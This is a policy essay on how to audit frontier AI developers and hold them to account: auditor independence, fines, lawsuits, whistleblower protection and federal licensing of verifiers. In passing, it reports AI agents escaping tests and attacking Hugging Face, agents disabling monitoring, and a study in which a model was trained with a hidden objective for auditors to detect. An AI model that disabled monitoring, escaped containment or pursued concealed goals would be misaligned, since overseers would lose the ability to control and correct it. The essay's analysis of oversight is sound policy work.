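The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of SB 813 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, it argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a registry could lend credibility to poor audits and "breed distrust". The warning is fair, because registration is weak evidence that an auditor can find a dangerous model. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards before the registry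 opens.

The registry may also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That money could instead pay for perhaps five to ten AAL-2 audits. But the registry covers auditors of many kinds of AI, not only auditors of frontier developers.

Virginia has taken a smaller step. The state directed a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that worked on the California and Illinois measures. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

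### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI matched the pledge. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow internal arguments about its risks and ask about a failed test the same day. An outside tester who receives a nearly finished model is much less likely to discover what the developer tried and abandoned.

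This kind of access could approach AAL-3, but AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the company pay the auditors. An evaluator who can read every document but needs permission to publish is well informed but not fully independent. The pledge can reassure outsiders only if they know who chooses the evaluators, who can remove them, and what the evaluators can report without the company's consent.

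Working inside a company can also wear down an evaluator's scepticism. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its failures. His 2009 report found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Those examiners worked for a public authority, so evaluators who depend on the company for their contract could face even more pressure to defer to it.

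Outside organisations tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release. Those tests were useful and came after the pledge, but outside organisations were testing unreleased models long before September. Pre-release tests therefore can't show that a company has kept the promise of a continuing presence during development.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

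Their trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, while the others kept the old system. The new rules changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
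- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was well above it. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when about 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems during the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that replacing dishonest auditors without changing the incentives wouldn't have been enough.

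The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction, which makes sense because the regulator could impose costly penalties on them, including closure, once it had accurate reports.

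The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or rechecks. It also depended on a regulator that could act on the reports. If an AI auditor gives an honest report only to the company, nobody outside gains any power to make the company respond.

### What carries over to a market of about five clients

An AI audit can be harder to check than a measurement of dust from a smokestack, which another engineer can repeat the next day. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a safety argument is convincing, and the developer may have changed the model by the time anyone checks that judgement. AI auditors also have far fewer potential clients than emissions auditors. Perhaps five developers would need the most demanding audits, and only a handful of organisations could carry them out.

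With so few clients available, even a scrupulous auditor can become too dependent on one of them for revenue. Brundage and colleagues note that rules on auditors' independence often use 10% or 15% of annual fees as a benchmark for dependence on a single client. An audit firm with five equal clients and no other work would get 20% of its revenue from each, and it would need at least seven to stay below 15%. A higher benchmark would be easier to meet, but it would allow the dependence that the rule is meant to prevent.

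A revenue rule also isn't enough to prevent capture. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron mattered much more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partners there, whose careers depended on it. Transparency Coalition argues that audit firms have a strong reason to be honest because one fraud can destroy them, as it destroyed Andersen. Andersen had that reason before Enron collapsed, and it didn't keep the people responsible for the account honest. A useful rule would therefore consider what both the firm and each lead auditor stand to gain from a client.

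Randomly assigning auditors would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, and stop auditors from winning next year's contract by pleasing this year's client. But it works less well in a small market. If one of four qualified firms is drawn at random each year, a developer has about a 76% chance of drawing any particular firm at least once in five years. The developer could try to stay on good terms with all four by offering them consulting work, so the rules would also have to restrict other business between developers and auditors.

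A simple random draw is harder still because auditors have different expertise. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo Research in deception by AI models, so neither could replace the other. It would be better to draw the lead auditor at random and let that auditor hire specialists. The lead auditor would answer for the whole report, and the developer would have no say in who took part.

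Pooled fees carry over well, because a common fund can work with five clients as easily as with 500. If five developers each paid $1.2 million a year, the fund would have $6 million, enough for five $1 million audits and $1 million for rechecks. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the fee would be 0.24% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues want research on alternatives to direct payment but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

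The fund would need a manager independent of the developers. If the developers controlled it together, auditors would still have to please them as a group. A public body could run it, perhaps the same one that licensed the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay the auditors, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. This gives insurers a good reason to want accurate audits when they would pay for the harm in full. But a policy would usually cap the payment for a catastrophe, so an insurer would have much less reason to care about damage above the cap.

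Rechecks may be the most useful part of the Gujarat system for AI, because a checker can sample individual findings even when there are very few companies. Suppose an audit contains 40 verifiable findings, three of them falsely favourable. If another team randomly rechecks eight, it has about a 50% chance of catching at least one false finding. If the auditor does the same thing each year for three years and is rechecked the same way, the chance rises to about 87%, which would worry an auditor who could lose their accreditation.

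A second team's check works best for facts, such as whether a test took place, whether its score was accurate and whether customers received the tested safeguards. Auditors would need to save the exact version of the model and classifier used in each test, or a later team couldn't tell a false report from a changed system. California's ten-year record rule would help. A second team can also criticise the reasoning behind judgements about adequacy, but disagreement isn't proof of dishonesty.

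A developer or government could also test auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reports a 2025 experiment, led by Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed, but such tests could reveal incompetence, which financial independence can't fix.

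Rotation limits how close an auditor and client become. American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change after five years, and European rules generally require listed companies to change audit firms after ten, though extensions are possible. AI companies change much faster than that, so a new auditor might spend months learning systems that the old one already understood. Replacing the lead auditor every two or three years while keeping some of the specialists seems a reasonable compromise. Changing the whole firm that often would use up the small supply of qualified firms and expose each developer's secrets to more people.

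### The security cost of letting auditors in

Deep access helps an auditor catch a misleading company, but it can also create a security risk. Someone who can copy a model's weights could sell or lose them, or a foreign intelligence service could steal them from that person. A few auditors add little to the risk at a company where hundreds of employees already have similar access. But someone who audits all five leading developers is a much more attractive target than an employee of one, because a single compromised account could expose secrets from all five.

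Most audits don't require the model's weights to leave the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, and dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. Companies already use similar arrangements in mergers, where a separate "clean team" studies a rival's confidential records and passes on only permitted conclusions. An audit can also run inside a protected computing environment that hides the model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for this, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

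The company's security rules can also conflict with the auditor's independence. If the company supplies the laptop and records every query, it may learn the auditor's private tests and train later models to pass them. The rules therefore have to protect the auditor's tests as well as the company's secrets. The company has to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, and a third party has to be able to check the logs.

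Some refusals will still be legitimate. A developer may have good reason to keep a complete set of weights, or the details of an unfixed security flaw, from a visiting team. Financial auditors who can't obtain enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor who couldn't examine the unreleased models should likewise leave them out of any favourable conclusion and state publicly that the company refused access.

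## What should follow when an assessment is false, careless or missing?

An auditor's report changes little if the developer can ignore it without consequences. The response should depend on whether the assessment was false, careless or missing, because a remedy that deters lying may do nothing about an honest company with a bad test.

The developer of Larch, the invented model, relies on a classifier to block dangerous biology questions. Suppose it reports that outsiders attacked the classifier 300 times without success, but leaves out that it has since loosened the classifier. That assessment is false, and hard to catch because only insiders know about the change. Suppose instead that the developer honestly reports that Larch gives novices little help, after a two-day trial that was too short to tell. The developer hid nothing, but the assessment was careless, and the developer needs a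 reason to run better trials, such as the prospect of paying for the harm. If the developer never ran a trial, outsiders may notice that it is missing, but they can't know what it would have found. A penalty for a missing assessment therefore has to apply whether or not Larch turns out to be dangerous.

California's SB 53 bans false statements and penalises a company for skipping an assessment it promised in its own framework. But a careless assessment may not break any rule, as long as the company followed its framework.

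### The size of the fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Punishable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Missing or non-compliant documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | Same as California |
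| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | Same as California, plus a missing outside audit (from 2028) |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Breaches of the Act's duties, incorrect or incomplete information, refusing access to a model |

The New York figures come from the amended text in New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026). The original act allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California made a similar cut, from $10 million to $1 million, before it passed SB 53, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Illinois also has a smaller penalty for paperwork. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*,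 a developer that doesn't file its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 for each day of delay.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for negligent breaches as well as deliberate ones. The EU penalties therefore cover some careless assessments that the state laws do not.

### What a fine has to outweigh

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is 20%, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $200,000.

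OpenAI's finance chief said that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a growing company's actual sales for the year are lower. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Even at $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be $600 million.

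The gain from a breach is much smaller than a company's revenue, though. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue could release a model a month early by skipping a proper assessment. Without the early release, customers would have kept paying for its older models that month, and many would have bought the new one later. Say the early release adds $50 million in profit.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 5% chance of paying | At 20% | At 100% |
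|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| $3 million | $150,000 | $600,000 | $3 million |
| 3% of $20 billion | $30 million | $120 million | $600 million |

Only the percentage fine can outweigh the $50 million gain, and only if a company has more than about an 8% chance of paying it. The $1 million fine would be too small even if the state caught every violation, because a company would save more than $1 million by avoiding a 15-hour delay.

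These figures understate the strength of the state laws in one respect, because the limit applies to each violation and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If every misleading statement counted separately, the total could grow, although at a 20% chance of paying it would take 250 violations to match the gain. Companies also care about their reputations, and many managers obey the law because it is the law. On the other hand, $600 million is the most the Commission could fine this company, and regulators seldom start with the maximum.

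### The first investigations and lawsuits

No fine under SB 53 has become public. In the largest cases so far, state attorneys general have relied on consumer-protection and nuisance law, most of it much older than frontier AI.

The case most relevant to safety assessments began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. He accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares.

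Bonta's allegations cover all three kinds of failure. He claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and didn't monitor them properly. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also stresses that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, as cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

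No court has tested any of this yet. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real organisations during tests. But a shared problem is a weak defence if all the laboratories could have fixed it cheaply. In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not supplying a radio, even though most other owners hadn't supplied them either.

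Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a court counted misleading statements about AI safety in a similar way, OpenAI could owe far more under the older law than under SB 53.

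Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. This matches the penalty to the gain, but it can't deter anyone by itself unless detection is certain. A company that loses its profits only one time in five still comes out ahead.

Other states have concentrated on harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The eight states also claim that OpenAI misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing, as Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports. They want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over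 rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida has asked for a temporary order barring work on frontier models without outside oversight.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. About two weeks later it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the agency had not said, when the inquiry became public, whether it had found any violation.

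The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It first obtains an order that tells the company what to do, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. For a developer that has never been under such an order, the immediate consequences are mostly legal fees, bad publicity and years of supervision.

### Suing for negligence

Private claimants can also sue. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven suits filed in California in November 2025. The claimants accuse OpenAI of negligence and wrongful death and argue that it released its GPT-4o model with inadequate safety measures.

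To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused the harm by doing so. A safety assessment can be evidence of whether the developer met that duty. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, already have some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

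A developer's own framework can be used against it in the same way. If the developer promised to let outsiders attack its safeguards and then released the model without doing so, a jury may hear about the broken promise. American courts generally treat a breach of internal rules as evidence of negligence, not proof, because otherwise a company with ambitious rules would be worse off than one with none.

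A test result that the company ignored is more damaging, because it shows that the company knew about the danger. Before Ford sold the Pinto, the company's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. A 13-year-old boy suffered severe burns in such a crash in 1972, and a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The judge cut them to $3.5 million. A developer that ignored a trial showing large uplift to novices could also face punitive damages.

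Causation is the hardest part to prove. A claimant would have to show that the model's help made a difference, even though the attacker may also have used textbooks, other models or a knowledgeable friend. New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. New York and Illinois also rule out private suits based on violations of their AI acts, so victims have to rely on ordinary law.

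European claimants may find it easier because new EU rules on defective products cover software and don't require proof of carelessness. The rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, a court can presume that its product was defective. A developer that lost or withheld its assessment could then be in a worse position than one that handed over an unflattering report.

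### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability works badly for the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the public would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the developer would be bankrupt after paying $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions.

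Insurance can help by making money available to victims and putting a price on risk in advance. An insurer might charge less to a developer with good safeguards, or refuse to cover one that hasn't run a proper trial. To do this well, the insurer has to know which safeguards matter, and it has no record of past AI catastrophes to base its prices on. It will also limit what it pays. If every developer is charged the same premium, insurance could even make developers less careful, because somebody else would pay for their accidents.

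The American nuclear industry shows one way to raise the limit. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to worry about one another's safety. AI developers could set up a similar pool, but with about five large members, it would depend heavily on each staying solvent.

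In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed instead that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a developer pays for the catastrophic risk while it still has the money. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate. But a court would have to estimate how close such an accident came to disaster, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to keep near misses quiet.

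### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would reward developers that meet a heightened standard of care with a safe harbour, meaning legal protection from certain lawsuits. Government would authorise several private bodies to oversee developers, and developers could choose to join one. If the body certified that a developer met the standard, victims could no longer sue the developer under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, for what its customers did with its models.

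Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, so he wants private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers could also share safety information through these bodies, since sharing it directly might break competition law. The protection would not cover civil-rights claims or consumer-protection claims, which the eight states rely on. It also would not have helped OpenAI much over Hugging Face, since no customer misused the model.

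The strongest objection to the arrangement is that it would leave some victims without compensation. Suppose a certified developer's classifier fails and a criminal with no money uses the model to poison a town's water. The victims would get nothing, even if the developer could have fixed the classifier for a few thousand dollars. Certification would also weaken the developer's incentive to exceed the standard, which matters in a field where last year's standard may be obsolete.

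Competition among the private bodies could make this worse. A developer would prefer the most lenient body that still offered full protection, much as the factories in Gujarat preferred lenient auditors. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. They would have to work quickly, because a lenient certifier could clear several models before government stepped in, and Ball expects government to adapt slowly.

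The bargain's appeal depends on how often courts would otherwise make developers pay for misuse. If this would be rare, developers have little reason to join and the careless ones will stay out, but if it would be common, the public gives up a valuable right. Too few cases have reached judgment to know which is closer to the truth. A sensible compromise would be for courts to presume that certified developers took reasonable care, unless a victim shows that the developer had ignored a warning. California's lawmakers considered some legal protection for certified developers in an early version of SB 813 and then dropped it.

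Kierans and colleagues would put more weight on records, with developers thoroughly documenting their safety decisions, including which risks they traded off and why. They suggest that a federal body could certify these practices and that certified developers could have their liability capped. A careful developer could also use its records to defend itself in court. They cite interviews in the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records can reduce a company's legal exposure and make insurance easier to get.

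Their scheme rewards developers for writing their assessments down, which a responsibility regime needs because nobody can check an unwritten assessment. But it works best for companies whose records make them look good. A developer that expects to find something alarming has more to fear from its own records. A liability cap also leaves victims of a catastrophe no better off than Ball's safe harbour does.

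### When it is cheaper not to know

In 1997 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that American law rewarded chemical makers for ignorance. Victims had to prove that a product had made them ill, often with research that only the manufacturer could do. A manufacturer that did no research was therefore hard to sue.

A developer could reason in the same way, as the invented figures from the cost argument show. One model in five was dangerous, the expected loss to the public averaged $100 million per model, and a reliable test cost $4 million. Suppose whenever the test finds a danger, the developer must spend $50 million on delay and better safeguards, which remove the risk. Testing then costs the developer $14 million on average. Without a test, victims have no record of what the developer knew, so suppose they would win only one case in ten. The developer's expected liability is then $10 million,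 so it saves $4 million on average by not testing.

Bonta's suit may strengthen this incentive. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers can see that publishing such findings helped a prosecutor. The legal theory also makes it riskier for developers to know about hazards. In 2017, a California court held three paint makers liable for a public nuisance partly because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing about the hazard.

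The suit also gives developers a reason to disclose incidents, because Bonta attacks OpenAI for those it didn't disclose. And developers can't stop testing altogether, since they need tests to find the faults that annoy customers. The incentive to skip tests is strongest for those with no commercial use, such as trials of whether novices can plan a bioweapon, which were already rare before the lawsuits.

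### Rules that make companies look

Mandatory tests are the most direct answer. A company can't save money by skipping a test if the law requires it, and the EU already requires evaluations of the most capable models. But companies may run a cheap version. Anthropic's trial in 2025 had eight to ten people in each group, whereas a trial needs about 64 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation. A useful rule would therefore specify how small an effect the test must be able to detect. The rule would need regular updates, and it could cover only dangers that somebody had already thought of.

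Protected reporting in aviation is a better model for dealing with surprises. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response. Pilots and controllers send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The FAA won't penalise a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots had distrusted an earlier version run by the FAA.

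AI developers have a similar need. Several companies' models escaped from tests in 2026, and one contractor ran some of those tests for more than one client. An early report of the first escape might have prevented some of the others. But SB 53 largely leaves out near misses. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. From January 2027, California will publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, but reporting an incident does not protect a developer from penalties.

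A protected reporting system should shield the report without excusing what happened. A prosecutor couldn't use the report as evidence but could still prove the same facts from logs or witnesses. Reports help only if somebody acts on them. After the first 737 MAX crash, American pilots used the aviation reporting system to describe unexpected nose-down movements in the aircraft, but it kept flying until the second crash.

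The remaining option is to penalise a company for not carrying out an assessment. Illinois does this when it fines a developer for having no outside audit. The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, roughly the price of a moderately thorough audit, so it would be too low if violations might go undetected. But a missing audit is easy to spot, because developers have to publish a summary of every audit.

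For a missing test, a legal presumption could work better than a fine. In the invented example, a fine would change the developer's decision only if it cost the developer more than $4 million on average, and the maximum fine is $1 million. Suppose instead that a court could presume that the missing test would have revealed the danger. If this raised the victims' chance of winning from 10% to 50%, the developer's expected liability would rise to $50 million, well above the $14 million cost of testing. Because no developer can test for everything, the presumption should apply only to tests that the law requires or that clear warning signs called for.

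Combining these measures makes sense because required tests, and a presumption against companies that skip them, suit known dangers, while protected reports are the better way to learn about unknown ones. None of the measures should protect a company that lies, since protection is offered in exchange for accurate reports.

### Employees who report what they see

A false assessment is hard to detect from outside, so most enforcement depends on somebody inside the company reporting it. Deterring companies takes both protection for whistleblowers and large penalties. In the early-release example, suppose that this protection raised the chance of paying a fine from 5% to 20%. The expected EU fine would rise from $30 million to $120 million and exceed the $50 million gain. Under California's $1 million limit, the expected fine would rise by only $150,000.

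SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in AGORA, such an employee may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. A developer may not retaliate or use a contract to keep the employee silent.

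Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois has adopted similar protections.

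Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) interprets SB 53 as limiting whistleblowers' relief to court orders and lawyers' fees, with no damages for a lost career. Employees outside the safety teams can report violations under California's general whistleblower law, whose remedies SB 53 leaves in place. But SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, and lawmakers removed contractors from its whistleblower protections before passing it. Excluding contractors is a serious gap when outside firms run some of the most dangerous tests, because their staff may be the first to see a model escape.

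American securities law goes further and pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar reward under SB 53 could be at most $300,000 for a single violation, which might not persuade an engineer whose shares in the company are worth millions to come forward. Under a 3% fine, the reward could be large enough to attract false or exaggerated reports, so officials would need the skill to recognize them.

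## What is left for government to do?

An engineer who reports that a safety assessment is false needs an official who can understand the evidence and act on it. People disagree about how much else government should do. Officials could check companies' reports, license private auditors, test models alongside the companies, or examine each developer and decide which models it may release. The more government does, the more experts it has to hire, and the easier it is for a company to blame the government when a model that passed turns out to be dangerous.

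Officials have the least to do under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies that signed it in September 2026 accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. California does not require them to have an outside auditor, and they agreed to one without waiting for Congress. But the accord has no legal force, and several developers have already weakened the pledges they made at Seoul.

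### Receiving and checking reports

California's SB 53 leaves developers to manage their own risks and gives the state evidence about how they do it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the case for this approach. Strict rules written now may lock in practices that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could expose the public to serious harm. A law can reduce both risks by making companies produce the evidence. Companies design their own safeguards, since they hold much of the expertise, and disclose how well these work, while public bodies check their claims. Later laws can then build on what officials have learned.

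This approach is cheap and was quick to introduce. It also keeps responsibility clear. California has approved nothing, so a developer whose model causes harm can't say that an official approved it.

California's SB 53 provides much weaker verification than the slogan "trust but verify" suggests. Ronald Reagan made the phrase famous during arms talks with the Soviet Union. Under a treaty the two countries signed in 1987, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and their counterparts did the same in Utah. By contrast, California's officials receive summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' complaints, but SB 53 gives them no routine right to test a model or see the records behind a summary.

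The Carnegie paper calls SB 53 a first step. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Sorting the incident reports could be a large job. If five developers each reported as many losses of control as OpenAI allegedly disclosed to investigators, about 80, a small state office would have some 400 to go through.

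Independent staff will be hard to find. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one author has joined the California office that receives developers' reports and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and wrote the private oversight proposal discussed earlier, now works at OpenAI.

### Licensing private checkers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would keep the companies' reports and add federally licensed private checkers. It would divide developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers. Each tier would have its own duties plus those of the tiers before it.

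| Tier | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Public report on each new model by release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework, annual compliance audit, quarterly summaries on internal use, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier |

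Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted rules to depend on research spending. The bill only partly does this, because its full duties apply only to developers that meet both the research spending and sales thresholds. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on research but sold nothing would have only the basic duties. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't extend the law to a smaller model that better training methods had made dangerous.

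The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, but none of the three state laws requires an adequacy assessment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers and could revoke their licences. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for correcting faults.

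Suppose Larch, the invented model, belongs to a very large developer, and its verifier decides the two-day trial with novices was too weak. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. By day 30 the government has a summary that includes this opinion, and the public has a redacted copy of the original report. If the developer later loosens the biology classifier and the verifier concludes that its earlier finding no longer holds, the verifier must report this within seven days.

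The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrections become mandatory, but doesn't itself order the developer to run a better trial. Until those rules exist, a developer that promised too little would face an unfavourable opinion but no clear penalty. Fines for withholding reports or access can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a month's delay could cost $30 million. That is still less than the $50 million the developer in the earlier example gained by releasing a model a month early.

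Licensing would let government use outside expertise without hiring all the experts itself, and somebody other than the developer would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The main weakness is that the developer still chooses and pays the verifier. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, but it doesn't create a common fund or assign verifiers at random.

The verifier also faces little risk from lawsuits. If a model it assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could lose its licence but would not owe the victims damages. Without this protection, perhaps nobody would apply for a licence, since no small firm could insure itself against a catastrophe.

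*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, offers a better compromise. Private verifiers could have some protection while government examiners cover the same risks, but would lose it once the public depended mainly on the verifiers' work. This would limit the protection to the period when a verifier's mistakes matter least.

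### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier judges whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

There is a good case for counting benefits as well as risks. A model that speeds up cancer research may justify more risk than one that writes advertisements, but a fixed limit on risk would treat them alike. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks.

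But the test can let a developer skip a cheap safeguard. Suppose a model will bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe and save $5 billion in expected losses, but the developer doesn't need it to pass. The operator of a British oil platform would have to install a comparable safeguard, because its cost is far from disproportionate to the risk it removes.

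The numbers would also be very uncertain. The developer would probably supply the forecast of benefits, and a larger market would make a larger risk acceptable. Customers and shareholders would receive much of the $30 billion, while other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. Congress could partly fix this by also requiring every safeguard whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes.

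### Orders to stop

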